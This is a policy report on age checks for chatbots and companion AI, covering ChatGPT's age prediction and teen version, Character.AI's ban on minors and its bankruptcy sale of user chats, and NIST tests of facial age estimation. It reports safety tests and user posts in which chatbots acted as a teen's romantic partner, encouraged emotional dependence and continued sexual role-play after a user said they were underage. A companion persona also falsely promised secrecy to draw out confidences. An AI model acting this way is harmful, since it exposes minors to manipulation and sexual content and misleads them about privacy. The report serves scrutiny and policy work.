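# Where age checks for chatbots and companion AI should sit: the service, the app store or the operating system

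## What age checks for chatbots involve, and where they can be placed

Age assurance means any method of finding out an internet user's age or age range. Germany has required it of sites that carry pornography since 2002. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes newer laws, including Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 and Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media, in force since December 2025. Age checks came later to chatbots, the most popular of which officially admit users from 13. Most American social media services set the same minimum because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of data about younger children without a parent's consent. As Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains, the act in practice lets a company accept a ticked box as a user's statement of age.

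Many younger children use chatbots anyway. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, reports that more than a third of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used one.

Governments that want a firmer check have to decide which company will make it. At the service level, it would be the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. At the app-store level, it would be the app store that distributes the chatbot, usually Apple's or Google's. At the operating-system level, it would be the company behind the software that runs the phone or computer.

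### Companion chatbots and the case for limits

Much of the pressure for age checks is about companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. On Character.AI, the most popular companion platform among teenagers, users talk to fictional personas, celebrities and anime figures or create their own characters, according to Michael Robb, who has studied teenagers' use of companions for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Legal definitions of companion chatbots vary, and some include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

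Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the newest survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, 33% of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. The sample includes adults aged 18 to 22 but no 13- or 14-year-olds.

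Surveys of American teenagers put the share who use AI for companionship anywhere from a tenth to nearly three quarters. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025, 16% had casual conversations with chatbots and 12% sought emotional support or advice from them. Courthouse News reports that the survey had 1,458 respondents, 64% of whom used chatbots. Only 9% had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* found that more than one in ten of some 5,500 students talked to AI for companionship, though all the students attended schools enrolled in the foundation's own programmes.

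Common Sense Media's 2025 survey gives a much higher estimate, with 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds having used a companion at least once and 52% using one several times a month. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* cites researcher Jacqueline Nesi's caution that these numbers may be slightly high if teenagers counted any chatbot. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, likewise suspect that such estimates differ because they use different definitions. Figures near Pew's 9% are probably the better guide for a law that covers only dedicated companion products, while a law that also covers ChatGPT would affect most American teenagers.

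Parents and lawmakers worry about how these conversations affect young people. Scientific American points to chatbots' constant availability, seemingly empathetic talk and confident manner, which also make them appealing. Younger teenagers trust AI companions significantly more than older teenagers do, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Survey evidence of harm is only suggestive. Students in the Jed Foundation's sample who turned to AI when in distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. But the foundation's head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR for *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that students already in distress may be more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks the effect may run in both directions.

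In September 2025 Megan Garcia told a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee about her son, who died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She asked companies to keep under-18s off their platforms, saying "don't make it 12+ in your app store: have proper age verification". An app store's age rating does not, on its own, keep children out. At the same hearing Senator Marsha Blackburn compared chatbots with liquor stores and strip clubs, whose owners face punishment if they let children in. Transformer identifies a weakness in this comparison, which is that a bouncer who glances at a driving licence keeps no copy of it.

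### Three steps and five methods

*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divides an age check into three steps. First, somebody assesses the user's age. Next, the result, which may be a birth date or only a range such as 13 to 17, goes to the company that will act on it. Finally, that company acts, for example by refusing the user, switching off a feature or changing the settings.

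One operator can take all three steps. Alternatively, a specialist firm can assess the user's age and send the operator the result, or an operating system can store the age and send apps an age range in a message called an age signal. Laws differ in how much of this work they assign to others. Britain's Online Safety Act leaves responsibility with the service. California's Digital Age Assurance Act gives the first two steps to the operating system's provider and the third to the app's developer. Texas's App Store Accountability Act requires the store to assess age and to block a minor's download until a parent agrees.

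Age assessments can rest on very different evidence. In self-declaration, the user states an age or birth date and nobody checks it. A parent's statement is better only if the adult is the parent and tells the truth. American app-store laws accept such statements for minors anyway, according to the *Bill Study* (2026), which examines Virginia's proposed version.

Age verification establishes age from an official source. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to show that its owner is present, or a bank or government agency that has already seen the user's papers confirms their age. This is the surest method, but it doesn't work for people without papers, including many young people. Lueks and colleagues note that Germany requires people to hold an identity document only from 16. A 14-year-old may therefore be unable to prove her age. Where the limit is 18,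 only adults have to prove their age, and everyone else is treated as a minor.

Age estimation is a statistical guess from a physical trait, usually a face image and sometimes a voice. It doesn't require identity documents, but it tends to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults, the people the check is meant to tell apart. Age inference is a statistical guess from account data and behaviour, such as the topics a user discusses and the hours of use. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the operator has to analyse their behaviour. Writers use the two terms differently. For example, Transformer uses "inference" for a linked credit card and "estimation" for guesses from behaviour.

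### One 14-year-old, three placements

Suppose a 14-year-old with her own phone wants to talk to a companion chatbot, and the law treats everyone under 18 as a minor.

At the service level, an underage user meets the check when she opens an account. The operator asks for her birth date. To catch a false date, the operator can require a face scan or an identity document, perhaps through an outside firm, or it can let her in and estimate her age from what she writes. The estimate needs some writing to work from, so she will probably have had a few conversations before the system flags her. The operator then closes the account or moves her to a version for teenagers. If she tries a rival's chatbot, she faces a new check or none at all.

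An app-store check happens before a minor sees the chatbot. The store assigns her an age category when she opens her store account and, under laws like Texas's, links that account to a parent's. When she tries to download the app, the store sends the parent a request showing the app's age rating and holds the download until the parent answers. The store can also pass her age category to the chatbot's operator. The check depends heavily on the rating, and the *Bill Study* explains that this rating comes from a questionnaire the developer fills in without independent confirmation. It also depends on the parent, who may tire of the requests and approve them unread. If an adult has already installed the app on a family tablet, the store has no download to check.

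In an age check at the operating-system level, somebody enters the user's birth date when setting up the phone. Apple's system works this way and assumes that a parent takes part. When the user opens the chatbot, the app requests an age signal, the operating system returns a range such as "13 to 17", and the operator applies its rule for that range. One entry serves every app, and no app needs the exact birth date, but a false date at setup also carries over to every app. Transformer mentions that users can get around the system by talking a parent into lying or by using a second phone.

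A user can reach a chatbot without a dedicated app by opening the operator's website in a browser, or by using a chatbot built into a search engine or a social media app.

| Placement | The chatbot's own app | The chatbot's website | A chatbot built into another app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service level | Covered | Covered, but a visitor without an account gives the operator little to assess | Covered if the company that runs the host app makes the check |
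| App-store level | Covered at download, if the app comes from the store | Not covered once the device has a browser, and new devices come with one | The store sees only the host app and its rating |
| Operating-system level | Covered if the app requests the signal | Covered only if the browser passes the signal on | The host app can request the signal and apply it to the chatbot alone |

Children use all of these routes, and on more than one device. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, 78% of those who used AI did so on their own device, 44% on a school computer or tablet and 26% on a shared family device. ChatGPT works without an account. Checks by the store or the operating system are especially difficult on computers, because people install software from many sources and can alter the system itself. Winecoff and Cooper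 think that making these checks as hard to get around on desktops as on phones would probably mean significant restrictions on what people can run, and they would limit any operating-system duty to mobile devices.

### Missed minors, restricted adults

Every age check makes two kinds of mistake. It treats some people under the age limit as adults (missed minors) and some adults as minors (restricted adults). With a given method, an operator can usually reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other.

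When a face scan estimates age, its errors gather near the age limit, and moving the pass mark shifts them from one group to another. In an invented example, the scan's guesses scatter around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the operator admits everyone whom the scan puts at 18 or over, about 37% of 17-year-olds and 9% of 14-year-olds get in, while 25% of 20-year-olds are turned away. Raising the pass mark to 21 lets in only 9% of 17-year-olds and 1% of 14-year-olds, but turns away 63% of 20-year-olds. Government tests supply real error rates, which follow the same pattern.

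A more accurate method reduces both errors. A second check for doubtful cases also helps, since the 20-year-old can show a passport, though this takes time and requires her to give the document to a company she doesn't know. It doesn't help adults without identity documents. Transformer cites a University of Maryland estimate that 2.6 million Americans have no government identification. According to the *Bill Study*, no system could stop every minor without also excluding a substantial number of adults.

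How much either mistake matters depends on what happens to users the check marks as minors. One policy is to shut them out, as Character.AI did for open-ended chat in November 2025 and as some US senators propose for companions generally. Both errors are then serious, because a missed minor gets the full product and an adult marked as a minor loses access to a lawful one. The alternative is to let minors keep access with protective settings by default. An adult marked as a minor then has a more restricted chatbot until she proves her age, which is a small inconvenience, so the operator can treat doubtful users as minors and miss fewer real ones. Winecoff and Cooper favour this approach and would judge a check by whether it meaningfully reduces risk, even if some minors get past it.

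Garcia's testimony challenges that position. She told the senators she did not think chatbots in their current form were safe for children, and a parent who agrees will see little use in a milder setting. But the *Bill Study* reports UNICEF's concern that excluding minors from regulated platforms may push them to less regulated ones, where they are harder to protect. Which side is right probably depends on the product. The case for a ban is much stronger for an app that offers only romantic role-play than for a general chatbot that also helps with algebra.

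The purpose of an age check limits where it can be placed. Winecoff and Cooper point out that an app store or operating system can only allow or block an entire app. That is enough to keep a 14-year-old off a companion app. But if the purpose is to let her use a chatbot for homework while preventing it from acting as her boyfriend, the chatbot's operator has to apply that restriction, whichever company found out her age.

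## ChatGPT and Character.AI: age checks run by the chatbot service

ChatGPT and Character.AI both check users' ages themselves. OpenAI moves ChatGPT accounts that seem to belong to minors into a version with extra protections, while Character.AI decided in 2025 to end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. A user wrongly judged to be under 18 therefore loses fairly little on ChatGPT, at least for now, but loses open-ended chat on Character.AI.

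### How ChatGPT sorts its users

In September 2025, OpenAI announced its plan to predict users' ages, weeks after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide. It conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It began the rollout on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later.

New ChatGPT users state their age, and anyone who answers 13 to 17 goes into the teen version. OpenAI then uses age inference, which it calls age prediction, to catch minors who claim to be adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the owner's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't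 disclose how much each signal counts, and it keeps adjusting the model as it learns which signals improve accuracy.

A 14-year-old who registers as 19 starts in the adult version. If the model later estimates that she is under 18, the service moves her account to the teen version, emails her and prompts her to verify her age. She can ignore both messages and keep using the account with the teen protections in place.

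OpenAI warns that its age predictions can change over time, so it may move an adult to the teen version of ChatGPT after a year on the ordinary one. An account moves from the teen version to the ordinary one when the system classifies its owner as an adult, or when a verified birth date shows that the owner has turned 18. OpenAI's stated policy is to apply the teen protections when the model isn't confident or has too little information.

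An adult placed in the teen version can appeal through Persona, an outside firm that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, as it may in Italy. With a document, Persona reads the birth date and compares the photo with the selfie. With a selfie alone, it can only estimate age from the face, so a young-looking 19-year-old without a passport or driving licence is least likely to win an appeal.

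Not everyone can appeal. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age, but its help page now lists verification as varying by account. According to the same page, some phones show a "Verify age" button to people who can't use it. Adults can still verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the ordinary version.

Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of the check. OpenAI never receives either, but it does receive a birth date or an age prediction. That is more than TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described after the January rollout, when OpenAI's help site mentioned only a yes-or-no answer. Users also have to trust Persona to meet the seven-day limit and keep its systems secure. Identity documents submitted for age checks have leaked before, including those of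 some Discord users in 2025.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona, an outside company, has verified the user. Someone who doesn't want her habits analysed can therefore give Persona a selfie or an identity document, if her account is eligible. Most users will never face that choice, but OpenAI analyses the habits of everyone it hasn't verified, including adults who gave their true age.

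### What is known about its errors

OpenAI has published no error rate for age prediction. The only public figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats the figure and gives OpenAI's reply that the system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, a 12% error rate would mean about 12 million minors classified as adults.

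The reports don't give the date of the 12% measurement or the ages of the people in it, and the system may have improved since. It's also unclear whether the figure covers all minors or only those who had claimed to be adults. If it includes teenagers who gave their real age, whom the system easily identifies, the miss rate among those who lied must be higher.

There is no figure for how many adults ChatGPT wrongly restricts. TechRadar found complaints from adults who had been put in teen mode, including long-standing subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, but complaints on Reddit can't be turned into a rate. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If about 900 million are adults and the system wrongly classifies 1% of them as minors, 9 million adults get the teen version. The 1% is hypothetical, but the example shows why OpenAI can't simply make the model quicker to classify users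 as minors.

No independent tester has measured either kind of error. In October 2025, *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called for outside auditors to test the system rigorously. A year later, the closest thing to an audit is a small experiment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission, and said directly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, sometimes repeating the age correctly, but it never moved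 an account to the teen version or asked a tester to verify their age.

This result is hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate. If each account had an independent 12% chance of slipping through, even three accounts would all do so only about 0.2% of the time. But the accounts weren't independent, since the same team wrote similarly for all of them. They were also new, and the model uses an account's age and patterns over time, so a week may be too short for it to classify them. The testers were all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and adults imitating 13-year-olds may produce different signals from real 13-year-olds.

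None of this explains why the system ignored a plain statement of age. OpenAI's policy is to choose the safer version when in doubt, and a user who says she is 13 ought to raise some doubt. The most likely explanation is that the model writing the replies and the model predicting age work separately, and that the age model gives a single remark little weight. That is partly reasonable, because adults write stories in a child's voice and parents type questions for their children. But asking users who say they are minors to verify their age would catch the most obvious cases, and the adults among them could correct the mistake with a selfie.

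### What the teen version changes

The protected version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since 18 August 2026, though it was not due to be fully available in Australia until September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). It runs inside the ordinary app as a set of filters, instructions and interface features that OpenAI switches on for an account. These reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot also should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

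Teenagers get a study mode that gives hints instead of answers, and OpenAI says it will not show them ads. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts about a possible crisis, but they can't read the conversations.

How much a minor loses when the age check misses them depends on how well the teen protections work, and the Institute's findings are mostly discouraging. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after, and it rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s. On the teen accounts, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play both before and after the launch, but less direct prompts got around this. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner. When testers said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it told them they didn't have to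 stop, in identical words before and after the launch.

The Institute's psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a referral to help. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, and the share that steered the teenager towards a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not be the only cause of these changes.

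Parental alerts did worse. Testers using more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, spoke openly of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it evaluates. The Institute also showed OpenAI a draft and corrected some facts. Neither the funding nor the draft review gives it an obvious reason to be harsh on OpenAI. But it is a campaigning organisation, and it did not check how consistently different raters scored the replies.

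The testers also compared accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and found no difference in language, topics or complexity. ChatGPT therefore separates users only at 18, and any more precise age range that an app store or operating system might send would change nothing in it today.

### An adult mode without a launch date

ChatGPT's versions for adults and minors differ less than OpenAI once intended. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from December, to "treat adult users like adults". A minor whom the age check missed would then have received sexual material as well as the ordinary adult chatbot.

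The investor Mark Cuban argued that parents wouldn't trust the age check for ChatGPT's planned erotic mode, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's wellbeing council, a group of eight researchers and other experts, unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council expected minors to find ways in, and it feared that users of any age would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. A better age check would address minors' access but not emotional dependence.

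OpenAI pushed the launch back to the first quarter of 2026 and then, in early March, postponed it again. At that stage it planned to allow erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video. Later that month, after resistance from staff, advisers and investors, it put the feature on hold indefinitely (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). According to Android Authority, the company told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

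In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, found no launch date for ChatGPT's adult content option, and adults who asked for erotica still ran into the usual restrictions.

The episode shows that the accuracy an age check needs depends on the product. A 12% miss rate may be tolerable when a missed minor gets a general chatbot that already refuses most erotica, but it is much harder to defend when the chatbot provides erotica on request. If OpenAI revives the feature, it could require Persona's check to unlock it and use inference for everything else. Minors could then unlock it only by getting past the stricter check, and adults with no interest in erotica wouldn't have to prove their age.

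### Character.AI shuts minors out

Before its ban, Character.AI gave teenagers a separate version that limited the chat styles they could choose. On 29 October 2025, while facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, the company announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day and lowered the cap as the date approached. Minors could keep their accounts and use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

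To enforce the rule, the company combined its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. Like OpenAI, it infers most people's ages and uses a face or document check for some.

It is not known how many minors still get past Character.AI's age check. The company has published no error rate, and nobody outside it has tested the check in the way the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the platform, describes enforcement as weak and a false age as easy to enter, but its evidence is anecdotal. Young people still share characters and funny conversations on TikTok, but these posts don't show the poster's age or whether the conversation took place before the ban.

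### Minors' data in the bankruptcy sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, including its users' conversations. Many of those users had told their chatbots things they had told nobody else, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged them to confide. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites a court filing in which a character posing as a therapist promised a tester that "anything you share here stays just between you and me".

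The company argued that its privacy policy allowed it to transfer the data. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, wanted a privacy ombudsman to advise the court, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge declined on 30 October to require one but encouraged the company to consider it.

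Two weeks later Character.AI chose an opening bidder for its app and user data, a one-day-old company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC that offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge insisted on a name, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts with sensitive chat histories, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

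The company announced the outcome of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The service will keep running, and users' data will transfer to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

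This exception covers only the accounts that the company's age check has identified as minors'. A 15-year-old who registered as 20 and never aroused suspicion counts as an adult in the company's records, so her conversations will pass to the buyer with the rest. Minors like her are also the most likely to have kept using open-ended chat after November 2025. An adult whom the model wrongly marked as a minor stands to lose her account and its history.

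The exception also doesn't settle what happens to the AI models. Jones argues that the company may have built them with data it had no legal right to collect, and wanted the court to pause the sale until the court had found out whether it did. Leaving the accounts out of the sale won't delete them, or remove minors' chats from the models if the company used those chats for training.

In October 2025, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights worried that age-check laws would give smaller AI firms another store of valuable data, and that firms with far less money than OpenAI, such as Character.AI, would be tempted to profit from it. When each operator runs its own check, every operator a user has tried holds her age and perhaps the evidence for it, including operators that go bankrupt.

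### What users say about restrictions

The best account of how people experience age limits comes from Reddit posts. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 895,600 public posts from 260 communities and searched them for words linked to chatbot attachment, distress and overuse. They then used a language model to pick out posts whose writers were probably aged 13 to 17. After further cleaning, the study used 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 writers. The study is mainly about overreliance, and age limits are one of many subjects it covers. It paraphrases the posts to protect the people who wrote them.

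The users who discussed age limits did not reject them outright. Several wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, but objected to losing everything else. One wrote that many teenagers use these apps mainly for comfort, creativity and help through hard times. Another had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that users can favour stronger protection and still find an abrupt, total ban harmful.

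Other posts are about the checks themselves. One user left a platform that had put them in a restricted mode and asked them to verify their face, because they feared being hacked or identified. Another told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, but it continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact between the characters. As in the ChatGPT test, stating an age in the conversation didn't trigger the protection the user expected.

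These posts don't show how common any of the experiences are. People who write about chatbots on Reddit are self-selected, and the search terms favoured those with strong attachments or problems. Teenagers who weren't bothered by a ban had little reason to post.

The researchers never verified anyone's age either. In a trial on 1,000 posts, the language model was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed 26% of the posts that should have had that label. It judged each post without months of account history, so these figures don't estimate ChatGPT's accuracy, but they do show how often a teenager can write something without giving away her age.

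### Did minors move to other chatbots?

Some of the users excluded from Character.AI presumably went elsewhere, but nobody has counted them. Namvarpour and colleagues did not measure moves between services, but the posts they studied show how users move. Some copied old conversations into new accounts to continue with the same characters, and one who couldn't bear to wait for access to return built a replacement with an AI coding tool. Another could have recreated a character on a different service but said it wouldn't feel like the same companion. Attachment may keep some users from switching, and it also gives them a reason to stay on Character.AI under a false age.

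The surveys don't show where Character.AI's users went after the ban. Pew's 9% figure for Character.AI dates from autumn 2025, around the time of the ban, and Pew has no later figure for comparison. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 survey, 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT far more than any other chatbot, at 40%. But ChatGPT was already the most popular before the ban, so its lead doesn't show whether Character.AI's users moved to it.

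A convincing answer would need a survey of the same teenagers before and after November 2025, or figures from rival companion apps on how many new accounts they gained that month and how old the owners were. The rivals are unlikely to volunteer such figures, because those with no serious age check don't know how old their users are, and a companion app would not want a regulator to see a sudden rise in teenage users.

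## Government tests of age estimation from faces and other signals

OpenAI and Character.AI publish no error rates for their age checks, so the best public evidence on how well software estimates age comes from outside tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the most detailed figures on faces. Its tests didn't involve chatbots, but they cover the kind of software used in selfie checks, which some ChatGPT users can take to prove they are adults. NIST did not test the inference from behaviour that puts those users in the teen version.

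The Australian government commissioned a broader test, the Age Assurance Technology Trial, before its minimum age for social media took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, ran the trial and examined products from dozens of suppliers, including document checks, face scans, inference and parental controls. It concluded in 2025 that age assurance could work in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively, though no single method suited every service. An operator choosing a face scan also needs to know how many 17-year-olds it will let through, which NIST publishes for each algorithm it tests.

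### How the US test works

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) divides a face check into four stages. Software finds the face in the image, checks that a living person is in front of the camera, estimates an age and compares the estimate with a threshold. NIST tests the last two stages. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own servers against photographs of people whose ages it has on record.

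*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photographs from four collections: visa applications made in Mexico, American police mugshots, portraits from US immigration offices, and webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States. The original report covered six algorithms, and an August 2025 update covers 33. NIST has kept adding results since then, including on 29 July 2026.

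The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office portraits, the August 2025 update found errors ranging from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst, with a median of 3.2. On a set of visa photographs that NIST first used in 2014, the best average error fell modestly over the following decade, from 4.3 years to 3.1.

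Picture quality matters a good deal. NIST's *daon_001* (2026), a results page for one algorithm, explains that the office portraits have a plain background and that the subjects took off their glasses. The border pictures often show a turned head in poor light. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, had an average error of 3.3 years on the office portraits and 4.3 years on the border pictures with its newest algorithm in the update. A teenager's selfie in a dim bedroom is probably more like the border pictures.

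Estimates also vary for the same person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself almost daily since 2000, and NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 of the portraits. Even the most consistent algorithm's estimates scattered by about two years, and the six in the original report all overestimated his age by about five years on average. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates shifted as he talked, smiled and frowned. A service that lets users retake a failed scan therefore gives a minor several chances to get an estimate above the age limit.

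### Teenagers near the limit

In one round of NIST's test, Yoti had the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms are generally more accurate on children than on adults. The most accurate algorithm had an average error of 0.34 years for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

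A small average error can still be too large for sorting teenagers by age. An average error of two years, for example, matters little when telling a 13-year-old from a 25-year-old, but it equals the gap between 14 and 16. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, has noted that current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can separate a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. A face scan therefore suits a chatbot rule with an age limit of 18 better than one that sets different protections for different teenage years.

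Average error also hides the mistakes that matter most to a service with an age limit. It counts an estimate three years too high the same as one three years too low, although only the high one lets a minor in. Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using it to judge age verification, and they report how often people of each age look older than a threshold. Suppose a service accepts anyone whom the software puts at 25 or over. On the office portraits, with equal weight for both sexes and six regions of birth, the algorithms let through these shares of minors:

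| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Yoti 003 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| ROC 000 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| Hangzhou AIlu 001 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

Of the 33 algorithms, half passed about 8% or more of the 17-year-olds. The worst passed more than half of them, even though passing required an estimated age at least eight years above their real age. So a parent can learn very little about how strict a check is from the words "facial age estimation" in a law or a privacy policy.

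### The buffer

These figures already include a margin for error. A service that must exclude under-18s can require anyone who looks under 25 to prove their age with a document, a credit card or some other evidence, much as shops ask young-looking customers for identification when selling alcohol. According to Rijo, this seven-year buffer has become standard for a limit of 18.

Hanaoka and colleagues measured how many minors pass and how many adults face a second check as the buffer widens, for suppliers including two of the best known. Their calculation covers minors aged 13 to 17, with less weight on the younger ones, and adults aged 18 to 71, with equal weight on each year of age.

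| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors who pass (Idemia 002) | Adults sent to a further check (Idemia 002) | Minors who pass (Yoti 003) | Adults sent to a further check (Yoti 003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 14.0% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.4% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | under 0.1% | 25.1% | 0.1% | 21.6% |

Idemia's algorithm with a threshold of 22 performs almost exactly like Yoti's with a threshold of 25, so a regulator that fixed the buffer in years would not fix how many minors get in. To do that, it would have to set the error rate. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the main American, British and European child-safety laws it reviewed sets one.

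The adult column probably understates the burden on a chatbot's users. NIST's calculation gives a 70-year-old as much weight as a 20-year-old, but hardly any 70-year-olds look under 25, so nearly all of the burden falls on young adults. With Idemia's algorithm and a threshold of 25, about 90% of 20-year-olds and 97% of 18-year-olds have to prove their age some other way. If a companion app's adult users are mostly in their early twenties, most of its customers would have to show a document after the face scan.

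NIST's more recent results show some improvement. In May 2026 the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate of minors passing at a threshold of 25, 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is higher than several of the 2025 rates above, presumably because the mix of ages or photographs was different, so the two sets of figures can't be used to measure how much the technology has improved.

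### Why half of those flagged may be adults

Error rates alone don't show how many people a check affects, because most services have many more adults than minors. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has one million users, of whom 10% are minors, roughly the share that ChatGPT's reported user numbers imply. The check wrongly passes 10% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults.

Of the 100,000 minors, the check flags 90,000 and misses 10,000. It also restricts 90,000 of the 900,000 adults, so half of the 180,000 people it flags are adults, even though it classifies nine in ten users correctly.

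The share of flagged users who are adults depends on what proportion of all users are minors. If 2% of the million users are minors, the same check flags 18,000 minors and 98,000 adults, so 84% of those flagged are adults. If 40% are minors, as might happen on a companion app popular with teenagers, adults make up 14% of those flagged.

When some teenagers give their real age, adults make up a larger share of the users flagged, because a model like ChatGPT's has to identify only the minors who lied. If half of the 100,000 minors give their real age, 50,000 minors remain among 900,000 adults. With the same error rates, the model flags 45,000 minors and 90,000 adults, so two-thirds of the users it flags are adults.

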